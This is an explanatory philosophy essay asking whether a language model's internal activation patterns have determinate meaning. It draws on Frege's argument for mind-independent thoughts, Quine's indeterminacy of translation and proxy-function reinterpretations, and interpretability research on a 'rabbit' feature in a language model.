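# Do neural networks have determinate content, or only a best interpretation?

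## What is determinate content, and what could settle what a network's states mean?

The content of a sentence, a belief or a state inside a machine is what it means or is about. Its content is determinate when exactly one of the rival accounts of what it means is correct. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what content is and whether it is ever determinate. Gottlob Frege held that the contents of sentences exist independently of any mind. W. V. Quine denied that there is a fact about which of several workable translations of a foreign language is right. Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational believer, a method he named the intentional stance.

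The same dispute arises over artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers say that a model believes something, or that a pattern of numbers inside it stands for a bridge or a city, but often several such statements fit everything they have measured. If one of them is right, the dispute is over whether a fact about the network makes it right independently of any interpretation, or whether it is right only because it is the best interpretation.

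### Language models

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 takes in as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which make the numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it. The last layer gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next.

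A neural network computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are multipliers that stay the same for every input, and models of the size that Millière and Buckner discuss have ten billion to a trillion of them. The activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from one particular input, so a text about gardening and a text about tax law produce different activations.

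Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. The training program feeds in a stretch of text such as "The cat is on the", compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After billions of such steps, the model predicts well on text of almost any kind. Nobody writes in a definition of "cat" or assigns a meaning to any pattern of activations. The patterns form as a by-product of lowering the prediction error.

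After this training, a model continues text without favouring true or useful answers, so developers train it further as an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same request. The developers train a separate model on these rankings to score answers, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Once the assistant is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its activations change with the text it is given.

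### Content, propositions and attitudes

A word's content differs from the things the word applies to. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, adapts an example from Quine that compares "renate" (a creature with kidneys) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart). The two words apply to exactly the same animals, yet "Dolly is a renate" and "Dolly is a cordate" mean different things. The name "Zeus" has a content but applies to nothing. In a network, it is fairly easy to find out which inputs go with which activations, but a complete list of those inputs could still not settle what the activations mean, just as a complete list of the animals with kidneys doesn't settle what "renate" means.

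The content of a whole statement is a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) stipulates that propositions are the shareable objects of belief and similar states, and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. A Frenchwoman and a Korean who both believe that Paris is in France believe the same true proposition, though they would put it in different words. This definition is meant to leave open whether propositions would exist without minds.

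A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief or desire, directed at a proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires identifying both the proposition and the attitude. Suppose we find only that a system's concepts of killing and of people are both active. That would fit an instruction to kill people, but it would fit an instruction not to kill them equally well. The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a war has broken out differs considerably from one that has the war as its goal. Chalmers also suggests that a network's activations would encode the attitudes active at a given moment, while its weights would encode standing attitudes, comparable to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

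Philosophers also distinguish a content from its vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries it, and *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) applies that distinction to language models. The ink of a printed word is a vehicle, and so is a pattern of activations if it represents anything. Examining a vehicle alone does not generally reveal its content. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the content of a string of bits depends on an external decoder. For example, one program can decode eight bits as the number 65 while another decodes the same bits as the letter A.

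### Original and derived content

It is natural to say that people supply the content of ink and bits. A thing's content is derived if the thing has it only because someone else gives it that content or uses it with that meaning, and original if the thing has it by itself. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate derived content with an encyclopedia, whose articles are about thousands of things only because people made it and consult it. The content would seem to remain derived if the articles were loaded into a computer that answers typed questions.

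Their other example shows derived content changing while the mechanism stays the same. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. It also goes into Q for some worthless slugs, which count as mistakes because the owners want quarters. Someone then moves the machine, unaltered, to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as the US quarter. The quarter-balboa is now the right coin, and the US quarter counts as a slug. According to believers in original content, among whom Dennett and Haugeland count Jerry Fodor and John Searle, Q never really meant anything, and talk of its meaning was only metaphor. Dennett and Haugeland favour denying that mental states are special in the way this contrast between original and derived content requires.

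A language model is only partly like the drinks machine. People built and use both, but engineers designed Q to detect quarters, whereas most of a language model's activation patterns arise in training without anyone planning them.

### The pattern R and its rival readings

Imagine a pattern of activations, R, in some language model. Researchers run a large number of texts through the model and find that R occurs when a text concerns rabbits and not otherwise. It is tempting to write "rabbit" beside it and move on. At least four labels fit, however:

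- *Rabbit.* R stands for the animals.
- *Undetached rabbit part.* R stands for parts of rabbits that are still attached to the rest: an ear, a hind leg, the left half.
- *The word "rabbit".* R stands for an item of English vocabulary.
- *Text likely to continue with rabbit words.* R stands for a statistical property of the text so far, namely that "burrow", "hutch" and the like are probable further on.

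The continuation reading is close to a position that people hold about language models in general. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes these models' internal states as encodings of the statistical structure of the training text, though it does not claim to prove that the models lack richer representations.

R is imaginary, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, contains something like it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had the model complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They studied it through features, which are components of a more readable substitute network that approximates the model's activations. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features that they labelled "rabbit", and the second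 line ended in "rabbit". At the end of that line they found other features, labelled "say 'rabbit'", which raise the probability of the word. The team chose the labels by looking at texts in which each feature occurs, and calls them very rough interpretations.

Lindsey and colleagues also artificially switched on the "rabbit" feature or a "green" feature in a sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended in the planted word in 70% of cases. One line planted with "rabbit" ended in "hare", which might be a near miss if the feature stands for a word, or a fair result if it stands for a kind of animal. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) have since steered rhymes in many other models with simpler tools. Steering shows that a pattern affects the output, which a correlation alone does not show, but all four labels could still apply to a pattern that leads to rabbit words.

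Correlation alone is even weaker evidence of content. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a mapping between a model's internal states and some state of affairs does not establish that the model represents it. Models with different designs can have internal states with similar geometry yet be sensitive to different properties of the input.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

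Some rival readings of R remain only because the researchers lack evidence. If they have tried only English texts, the rabbit reading and the word reading fit equally well. A French text about a *lapin*, or an English text that describes the animal without naming it, would help to separate them. The rabbit-part reading is harder to rule out. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always present together, so a record of when R occurs will not favour either reading. Quine made the corresponding claim about language. As Williams (2008) restates it in *Gavagai again*, one can take the word "rabbit" to refer to rabbits or to their undetached parts without much effect on which sentences come out true.

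If no possible test could decide between two readings of a network's states, one reading might still be correct, or there might be no fact about which is correct. A. W. Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, considers two accounts that contradict each other but are compatible with all the same possible evidence. If some fact makes one account true and the other false, the evidence merely underdetermines the choice. If there is no such fact, the choice is indeterminate. Quine finds mere underdetermination in natural science. Two theories may give the universe different geometries and compensate by supposing that bodies shrink and stretch as they move. He holds that one of these theories is true even though no possible evidence could tell them apart. But he thinks that what the words of a language refer to is indeterminate.

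Moore himself holds that one of the two accounts is true even in the indeterminate case, and grants that many readers will find this absurd. Indeterminacy more usually means that nothing, known or unknown, makes one rival correct and the others wrong.

If R's content is underdetermined, R stands for rabbits, say, but nobody can show that it does, whereas if its content is indeterminate, there is no fact about which of the rival contents R has. A failure to find a deciding test is compatible with either, so anyone who claims indeterminacy needs a further argument. The claim is also limited to the choice between the rivals. It may be a fact that R has to do with rabbits and not teapots, even if no fact settles whether R stands for rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

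Researchers with full access to a neural network can record every weight and, for any input they choose, every activation, which they can't do with a human brain. If two interpretations of the network's states still fit equally well, missing measurements of its internals are a less plausible explanation than they would be for a brain. However, the network's training history and the connection between the text and the world outside it might still favor one interpretation.

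### Three claims of independence

Calling content objective, or independent of interpretation, can mean any of three things. The first is that contents exist whether or not anyone thinks them. Frege believed this of propositions, which he called thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that they need no owner and can be true even if no one grasps them. The second is that a particular system has a given content whatever anyone judges. R might stand for rabbits even if every researcher took it to stand for a word. The third and most demanding is that the fact about what R stands for comes before all standards of interpretation. On this view, an interpretation of R is correct because it matches that fact, and the fact does not consist even partly in the interpretation's being a good one.

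One can accept that contents exist without minds and still reject priority. If Frege was right, there is a proposition that a rabbit is in the garden, another that an undetached rabbit part is in the garden, and another about the word "rabbit". Their existence does not connect R with rabbits in particular. Two people could agree about which propositions exist and still disagree about R, and one of them could consistently hold that only the best interpretation connects R with anything.

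One can also accept that R has its content whatever anyone judges, and still reject priority. The shortest road between two towns is the shortest even if every driver believes otherwise, but what makes it the shortest is how the roads compare by one standard, length. Similarly, suppose the rabbit reading of R is better than its rivals by the standards of good explanation. According to objective interpretationism, R then stands for rabbits, even if nobody has thought of that reading or a bad argument has led everyone to reject it. But R's standing for rabbits consists in that reading's being the best, so there is no earlier fact for the reading to match.

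That leaves three answers to test. The most demanding is that R has determinate content only if some fact gives it that content, and that fact doesn't consist in an interpretation being the best one. A more modest answer is that the best interpretation is enough to give R determinate content, and that which interpretation is best is an objective matter. The sceptical answer is that no fact of either kind makes one reading of R right and its rivals wrong, even if one reading is more convenient.

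## Why did Frege hold that thoughts do not depend on any mind?

If the pattern R stands for rabbits however anyone interprets it, then there must be some content that it has. Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a German mathematician and logician, gave the best-known argument that contents exist whether or not anyone thinks them. He came to the subject through arithmetic. According to the translators' introduction to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, he wanted to identify a few basic laws of logic and sound rules of inference, and then prove the laws of arithmetic from them without gaps. If the laws of logic only described how people happen to think, such proofs would make arithmetic a matter of human psychology too.

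### Laws of truth and habits of thinking

Some logicians of Frege's time took logic to describe human thinking, a view called psychologism. Frege attacked it at length in his 1893 foreword to *Basic Laws*, mainly targeting Benno Erdmann, whose *Logik* had appeared the year before. According to Frege, Erdmann based truth on general agreement among those who judge. Frege replied that being true is different from being taken to be true, whether by one person, by many or by everyone. If it is true that he is writing in his room on 13 July 1893 while the wind howls outside, it remains true even if everybody later thinks it false.

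Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke. Eine logische Untersuchung* ("The Thought"), added that superstition has causes just as knowledge does. If a teacher drills one pupil to say that seven and five make twelve, and another to say thirteen, the same psychological laws explain both beliefs, so the explanation does not prove either one. Frege held that logic is the study of the laws of truth, and that rules about how people ought to judge and infer follow from those laws.

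### Sense and reference

Frege also needed to say what kind of thing is true or false. In "On Sense and Reference" (1892), he separated an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but the first presents it as a bright body seen before sunrise and the second as one seen after sunset. People had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, whereas the statement that the morning star is the morning star is trivial. If each name contributed only its reference, the two statements would have the same content.

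Frege calls the sense of a complete statement a thought. In English the word suggests an event in somebody's head, and Dejnožka (2022) considers "proposition" a better word for what Frege meant. A thought in this sense doesn't contain the things it is about. In a passage that Dejnožka quotes, Frege remarks that the Sun can't be part of a thought.

For Frege, two sentences express different thoughts if a rational person who understands both could accept one and doubt or reject the other. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star might believe that the morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun and deny that the evening star is. So the two sentences express different thoughts, even though both are about Venus and one cannot be true without the other.

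In "The Thought", Frege applies the same idea to the name of an invented doctor, Gustav Lauben. Leo Peter knows Lauben as the only doctor living at a certain address. Herbert Garner knows him only as the man born in a certain place on 13 September 1875. They use the name for the same man, but they connect different thoughts with "Dr. Gustav Lauben has been wounded", and Frege concludes that as far as this name goes they do not speak the same language. Other differences of wording do not change the thought. Replacing "and" with "but", making an active sentence passive, or choosing among the German words *Pferd*, *Ross* and *Gaul* for a horse may change the tone or hint at something, but it doesn't affect what is true or false.

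By this test, the rabbit and rabbit-part readings of R give it different contents, because someone who had never thought about undetached parts of animals could accept "A rabbit is in the garden" but hesitate over "An undetached rabbit part is in the garden".

### The argument for a third realm

In "The Thought", Frege asks whether thoughts are physical things or ideas in people's minds. By ideas, he means sense impressions, feelings, moods, wishes and products of the imagination. Nobody can see or touch an idea. An idea also needs an owner, since a pain or a mood can't exist unless somebody has it, and no idea can have more than one owner. Frege imagines picking a strawberry with a colour-blind companion. They both see the same strawberry, but each has his own impression of it. Frege thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the companion sees the leaves as red or the berry as green, since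 nobody can bring two people's impressions together in one consciousness and compare them.

Frege argues that what we judge to be true or false is not an idea, because mathematicians do contradict each other about one and the same theorem. If the Pythagorean theorem were an idea, each mathematician would have a private theorem, and we ought to speak of "my Pythagorean theorem" and "yours". One mathematician could never contradict another, and there would be no science for people to share. Frege compares such mathematicians to two people who argue over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, when each means the note in his own pocket.

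A thought is not a physical thing either. People learn that the sun has risen by looking, but the thought *that the sun has risen* does not send rays into their eyes as the sun does. The theorem was also true before anyone thought of it. An astronomer can apply a mathematical truth to events that took place before anyone on Earth had recognised that truth. Frege compares the theorem to a planet, which was already interacting with other planets before anybody saw it.

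Frege considers an apparent counterexample, the thought that a certain tree has green leaves, which seems true today but false in six months. He answers that the words alone do not express a complete thought, because the time of speaking is part of what expresses it. The same words spoken in summer and in winter express two different thoughts, each timelessly true or timelessly false.

Frege concludes that thoughts belong to a "third realm". Like ideas, they cannot be perceived by the senses, but like physical things, they need no owner.

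A critic can object that thoughts could still be mental even if they are not private. Two patients can have the same kind of headache, though each has their own, and perhaps two mathematicians share a theorem in the same way, by performing the same kind of mental act. Frege denies that we can compare ideas across minds, but this seems too strong, since doctors routinely classify different patients' pains as alike. His point about time is a stronger reply. If the theorem was true before there were any mathematicians, the critic has to say that kinds of mental act exist and can be true before anyone performs them. These kinds would then be nearly as independent of actual thinkers as Frege's thoughts are.

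### Grasping a thought

Frege says that we grasp a thought, because we don't see it as we see a star or have it as we have a pain. He admits in a note that the word is figurative. For Frege, to think is to grasp a thought, to judge is to acknowledge that it is true, and to assert is to make that judgement known. The question "Is Paris in France?" and the statement "Paris is in France" contain the same thought, so we can grasp a thought without judging it true.

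For Frege, the thinker owns the act of thinking but not the thought. He writes that something in the thinker's consciousness must be aimed at the thought, and he warns against confusing it with the thought itself, just as the star Algol differs from anyone's idea of Algol. He does not explain what this aiming consists in. In a draft on logic from 1897, which he left unpublished, he called grasping a thought perhaps the most mysterious process of all, because it takes place at the very edge of the mental. He wrote there that it was enough for his purposes that we can grasp thoughts and recognise them as true, and that how we do it was a separate question. This is reasonable for a logician, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens in the head of the person following it. But how we grasp thoughts is the main question for anyone who wants to know what R stands for.

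### Which thought does a thinker grasp?

Presumably, an astronomer's idea is of Algol rather than some similar star partly because light from Algol reached a telescope. Thoughts give off no light, so they can't be linked to a thinker in this way. Frege also holds that thoughts are timeless and do not change in any essential respect, so the third realm would be the same whichever of the rival contents R had.

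If Frege's argument works, it therefore establishes only the first of the three claims of independence. He never doubted the second, that a particular thinker has a particular content whatever anyone judges, but he did not explain it. He assumed in his argument that two mathematicians can judge the same thought.

A sceptic could accept most of this and still deny that the shared content is determinate. For two people to contradict each other, one must affirm the content that the other denies. But suppose that several interpretations of their shared language work equally well, and that each gives a sentence the same content for both speakers. The two people then contradict each other on every interpretation, even if there is no fact about which interpretation is right. Frege's example supports a shared content, but it takes a further argument to show that there is a fact about which content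 they share.

His test for whether two thoughts differ doesn't supply that argument. Suppose a language model answers yes when asked whether the morning star is a planet, and no when asked the same about the evening star. If these answers express judgements, the model connects different senses with the two names. But they might only reflect which words usually follow each name in the training text. To apply the test, we must already know that the model accepts or rejects something and that it understands the sentences. Even then, the test shows that two contents differ, but not what either of them is.

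People also cannot display a thought directly to show which one they mean. In another note, Frege regrets that he can't show his audience a thought as a mineralogist can show a rock crystal. He has to present it in a sentence, and the figurative character of language keeps interfering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* describes his work as a continuous struggle against such distortions. A researcher who writes "rabbit" beside R is in much the same position, because the label also needs interpreting. Saul Kripke later complained that grasping a sense does not answer a sceptic about meaning.

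### Access to the third realm

Even someone who sets R aside may wonder how a mind could have access to the third realm. Burge points out in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm* that Frege wanted to make the nature of our arithmetical knowledge intelligible but said very little about how we know the foundations of arithmetic. If thoughts lie outside minds and do not act on them as physical things do, it is unclear how anyone could learn about them by reasoning.

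Frege anticipated the complaint, which assumes that only the senses can tell us about anything beyond our own minds. He answers that the senses alone cannot do this either. Two people looking at a tree have different retinal images and different impressions, but they see the tree in the same place. Perceiving the outer world therefore requires something non-sensory in addition to impressions, and Frege suggests that something of this sort might also lead us to thoughts when no impressions are involved.

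This makes thoughts look less peculiar, but it doesn't explain how anyone grasps them. Frege describes how light from a tree passes through the eye and stimulates the optic nerve. This chain doesn't fully explain perception, but it helps explain why we see that tree and not another, and Frege describes no similar chain for thoughts.

Frege does try to explain how thoughts affect the world, since he concedes that a thing with no effects at all would be nothing to us. A person grasps the Pythagorean theorem, accepts it and applies it in deciding what to do, and the decision causes physical motion. A hammer changes slightly under the pressure of the hand when we pass it to someone, but a thought changes only in inessential ways when someone grasps it, and Frege says that its effects depend on what thinkers do. If he is right, all the causes that an observer could trace belong to the thinker.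 In a network they would be activations, and the observer would still have to establish which thought those activations are directed at.

The objection may also depend on taking the word "realm" too literally. On the Platonist reading of Frege, which Kamangar (2021) calls dominant, thoughts are entities in the third realm, and they explain what people do when they grasp, judge and reason. Other readers think Frege was redescribing the difference between two uses of language, asserting something as true and expressing a private feeling. Dejnožka argues that senses are not objects in Frege's technical use of that word, and Michael Dummett, a leading interpreter of Frege, came to agree that even thoughts are not. If thoughts are not objects, the problem of how people reach them is less pressing. But then something in people's practice has to determine that they are asserting one thing and not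 another, and Frege does not say what.

A related proposal is that propositions merely classify mental states, as numbers on a scale classify weights. Frege could object that the theorem was true when there were no mental states to classify. This objection isn't decisive, because a system of classification can include categories that nothing yet falls under. An advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require any mysterious contact between a mind and an abstract thing. But its defenders must still explain which features of a state make one classification correct.

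### Beings with a different logic

In the foreword to *Basic Laws*, Frege imagines beings whose laws of thinking contradict ours. A psychological logician could only report that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege says he would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness. If logical laws are laws of truth, it makes sense to ask who is right, and a being that rejects a true law is mistaken even if rejecting it feels natural.

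This can sound dogmatic, because the beings might say the same about us. Frege admits that logic can justify one of its laws only by deriving it from others, and that it cannot justify the most basic ones. He neither accepts nor disputes the claim that we can't give up the law that everything is identical with itself without throwing our thinking into confusion, but he notes that this would explain only why we take the law to be true. So he has no argument that the imagined beings would have to accept. His defence is that if "true for them" only means that they accept something, the psychological logician has stopped talking about truth.

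Before calling the beings mad, Frege must know that they deny the very thought we accept, and this defence does not show that they do. Suppose they affirm a sentence we translate as "It is raining and it is not raining". They may be contradicting themselves, or the word we translate as "not" may mean something else, in which case our translation is wrong and they have made no logical mistake. The same doubt arises when a language model affirms a sentence and, a few lines later, its apparent negation. Even if the law of contradiction holds for every possible thinker, we cannot use it to determine whether the model has contradicted itself or we have misread the model.

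## Why did Quine deny that there is a fact about the right translation?

Frege's imagined beings may be contradicting themselves, or we may be mistranslating their word for "not". W. V. Quine (1908–2000), an American philosopher and logician, blamed the translation in a similar case. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine supposes that someone reports a people who accept sentences of the form "p and not p". He remarks that a careless translator can make any people sound as strange as he likes, and that a better one would read the sentences so that they obey our logic. But then the translator is supplying part of what the speakers supposedly mean, and Quine asks how much of the rest the translator supplies too.

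Quine calls his thesis the indeterminacy of translation. A translation manual, in his sense, gives an English sentence for every sentence of a foreign language. He claims that two manuals could both fit everything the foreign speakers say or would say in any situation, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He also claims that there is no fact about which manual is right. According to *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005), the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this might be the most discussed philosophical argument since Kant.

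The thesis opposes a picture of meaning that Quine mocks in his lecture "Ontological Relativity" (1968), quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013). In this picture, meanings are like exhibits in a museum and words are their labels, so changing languages only changes the labels. Frege's third realm fits this picture well. Quine thinks that meaning belongs to the same world as everything else, and that we should study it as natural scientists study their subjects.

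### Radical translation and stimulus meaning

Quine imagines a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. He has no interpreter and no related language to help him. He can observe only what affects the speakers' senses and how they behave. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist can't test his guess about "Gavagai" just by listening. Suppose that three of the local sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer one sentence at a time, so he never learns that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". He has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and recognise "yes" and "no" in the replies. If the replies to his questions are usually "Evet" or "Yok", he can repeat the speakers' own remarks back to them. If they mostly answer "Evet", he takes it to mean "yes", and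 he can revise this later if his other translations go badly.

A convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one, so Quine describes the speaker's answers in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light that reaches the eye over a short period. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is a pair of classes, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent and those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation counts as prompting assent only if the speaker would dissent after some other stimulation and then switch to assent after this one. Without that condition, a man who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe would assent to a sentence about it all day, and everything he saw would count as part of its stimulus meaning.

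Quine doesn't claim that sentences with the same stimulus meaning always have the same ordinary meaning. Suppose a certain fly lives near rabbits, and the speakers know this but the linguist doesn't. The speakers will assent to "Gavagai?" when they see the fly beside a half-hidden animal, though the linguist would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine sees no experimental way to decide whether the fly belongs to the meaning of "Gavagai" or to the speakers' knowledge about rabbits.

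Some sentences nevertheless have nearly the same stimulus meaning for everyone in a community. Quine calls these observation sentences, and he thinks that translating them is ordinary science. When the linguist translates the whole sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit", he may be wrong, but there is a fact about whether he is.

### From sentences to words

The difficulty starts when the linguist infers that the *word* "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might instead refer to undetached rabbit parts, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), to the single scattered object that consists of all rabbits, or to the abstract property of rabbithood. Speakers would assent in response to the same stimulations in every case. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one and to a stage of one.

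To test whether "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule that meaning out, since an ear is not a foot. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he can ask this only if he has already translated some local expression as "is the same as". If that expression instead means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about parts will also answer "yes".

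The linguist can settle some things without deciding such questions. He can translate observation sentences. He can find a word for "not", because adding it to a short sentence that speakers accept makes them reject it, and adding it to one they reject makes them accept it. He can pick out the sentences that speakers accept whatever stimulation they receive, and he can establish that two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for a speaker, even if he can't translate either of them.

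To go further, the linguist divides what he hears into recurring pieces and pairs these with English words and constructions. Quine calls the pairings *analytical hypotheses*. They include the decisions about plurals, pronouns and "the same" that determine how the linguist reads "gavagai". In "Ontological Relativity", Quine says linguists choose "rabbit" because they follow the rule that a short word probably stands for a whole, lasting object that moves against a contrasting background. Quine thinks this rule is sensible, but that the linguist imposes it on the speakers.

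Quine argues that even a fluent bilingual could not settle which translation is right. He grants that she may have a way of matching the two languages, and that it may be located somewhere in her nerves. But a second bilingual could match them differently while speaking each language exactly as the first does, and the two would differ only when asked to translate.

### Three cities and their names

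The rabbit examples suggest that how people use whole sentences does not settle what the individual words refer to. Quine has a simpler argument for the same conclusion, which Reynolds calls Quine's favourite in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*. It uses a *proxy function*, an explicit rule that replaces each object with another and never gives two objects the same replacement.

Suppose a small language is only about Paris, Rome and Oslo, and a function *f* maps Paris to Rome, Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Paris. We can use *f* to reinterpret the language. Each name now refers to the city that *f* assigns to its old referent, and each predicate is true of the cities that *f* assigns to the ones it was true of before.

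| Expression | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Oslo |
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Paris |
| "is in France" | true of Paris | true of Rome |
| "is in Italy" | true of Rome | true of Oslo |
| "is north of" | true of Oslo and Paris, Oslo and Rome, Paris and Rome, in that order | true of Paris and Rome, Paris and Oslo, Rome and Oslo, in that order |

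"Paris is in France" is true on the usual reading. It is also true on the shifted reading, where "Paris" refers to Rome and "is in France" is true of Rome. "Rome is in France" is false on the usual reading and stays false on the shifted one, where "Rome" refers to Oslo and "is in France" is not true of Oslo. "Oslo is north of Rome" stays true because it is now about Paris and Oslo, and the shifted "is north of" is true of them in that order. "Rome is north of Paris" stays false because it is now about Oslo and Rome, and the shifted "is north of" is not true of them in that order.

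The same holds for every sentence of the language. If a name refers to *a* and a predicate is true of the members of a set *F*, the simple sentence that joins them is true when *a* is in *F*. After the shift, it is true when *f*(*a*) is one of the replacements for the members of *F*. Because *f* never gives two things the same replacement, this happens exactly when *a* is in *F*. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Some city is in France" keeps its truth value too, since *f* only rearranges the same three cities.

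The replacement objects can be much stranger than cities. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a teaching handout, replaces each object with everything in the world except that object. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything that consists of the whole world except some tall thing. So "Harry is tall" is true on this reading if Harry is tall.

Putnam proved a more general result in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). For almost any language, there is a second assignment of reference that disagrees with the first but makes exactly the same sentences true in every possible situation. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet "A cat is on a mat" is true in just the situations where some cat is on some mat. Even fixing the conditions under which every sentence is true would not rule out the shifted readings, so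 it would not determine what the words refer to.

Most people will feel that the shifted predicates are artificial, and David Lewis later argued that reference favours natural properties over artificial ones. But truth values alone do not give the usual reading this advantage. The shift also changes less than it seems to, which is a better reason for caution. If the content of a sentence is just the set of situations in which it is true, Putnam's rearrangement does not change the content of any whole sentence. It changes the content only if we distinguish contents more finely, as Frege did. Someone could believe that Paris is in France and have no opinion about which city comes after which in an invented sequence, so by Frege's test the usual and shifted readings express different thoughts.

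### The argument from physical theory

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine complained that readers had taken "gavagai" to be the basis of his thesis and hoped to refute it by solving the example. He now said that the example showed at most that the reference of *words* is inscrutable. As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" has a good translation, since "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" all have the same stimulus meaning. He gave a different argument to show that translations of whole *sentences* can conflict.

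Quine's argument starts from the underdetermination of physics, as with the two rival geometries of the universe. He thinks that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still both fit everything observable at any place and time, whether or not anyone observed it.

Suppose a linguist has to translate the work of a foreign physicist whose language is completely unknown. The linguist first matches observation sentences by their stimulus meanings. He then needs analytical hypotheses to translate the theoretical sentences, and he tests these mainly by checking whether the observation sentences that follow from the theory match up. But A and B have the same observational consequences, so he can read the physicist as believing either one, and some of the physicist's sentences may be true on one reading and false on the other.

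Sometimes one reading gives much shorter and more direct translations, and Quine allows that this could guide the choice. Sometimes both are so cumbersome that the linguist would do better to attribute some other theory to the physicist, or no coherent theory at all. But A and B might work about equally well, with awkward translations in different places. Showing the physicist new data would not help, because both theories fit all possible data. Asking him would not help either, because he would answer in the language the linguist is trying to translate. According to Quine, the linguist would settle on whichever system of translation he thought of first.

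The argument's reach depends on how much of our knowledge observation leaves open. Quine says that readers who think it leaves open only the most speculative physics need accept indeterminacy only there. He thinks indeterminacy extends to the ordinary features of ordinary objects, but he doesn't argue for that in the paper. He later weakened his position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he largely gave up the claim that the rival theories contradict each other, and late in his career he called the indeterminacy of whole sentences a conjecture.

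The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that Quine assumes what he needs to prove. Quine says that the linguist can rely only on the matching of observation sentences. If he means that this matching includes every fact about correct translation, he has already assumed that theoretical sentences have no determinate translation, and he doesn't need A and B. If he doesn't mean that, some other fact might show which theory the physicist believes. Kirk seems right that Quine needs a separate reason to think that no other fact is relevant. Quine tries to find one in his view of what facts are.

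### What "no fact of the matter" means

Quine held that nothing can change unless something physical changes. For example, there are facts about a gas's temperature because the average energy of its molecules fixes that temperature. But if two conflicting translation manuals are both compatible with all the physical facts, there is no fact about which is right, so the choice between them is indeterminate and not merely underdetermined by the evidence.

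The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that many theories fit any set of data, in science as much as in translation. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about tables and trees, so he saw no reason to conclude it about translation.

Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the point. When two theories of nature, A and B, both fit all the evidence, we adopt one, say A, and treat its claims about the world as fact. Even then, we can translate a foreign physicist as believing either A or B, and none of the facts we accept along with A settles which translation is right.

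This distinguishes translation from physics only if Quine is right about what A contains. Chomsky could say that a complete theory of nature includes a theory of speakers' minds that specifies what they believe. Quine would then have to show that the physical facts don't support that theory. In *Word and Object* he considers mainly how speakers are disposed to behave and deliberately leaves out what happens in their heads, but a full set of physical facts would include facts about the brain.

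Quine did consider the brain in 1970. He agreed that every genuinely distinct mental state should have a distinct physical mechanism, but he saw no reason to expect one for every distinction that people can express in the traditional vocabulary of belief and meaning. The fact that we can say "he believes A and not B" doesn't mean that something in the physicist's brain corresponds to the difference. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

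A critic in the philosophy journal *Synthese* pointed out another gap, between Quine's definition and his arguments. By Quine's strict definition, there is no fact of the matter between two manuals only if they are physically equivalent, meaning that every way the physical world could have been fits both manuals or neither. His arguments show at most that both manuals fit the world as it is, which is weaker than physical equivalence. If the speakers had used some of their words very differently, one manual might have fitted their speech and the other not.

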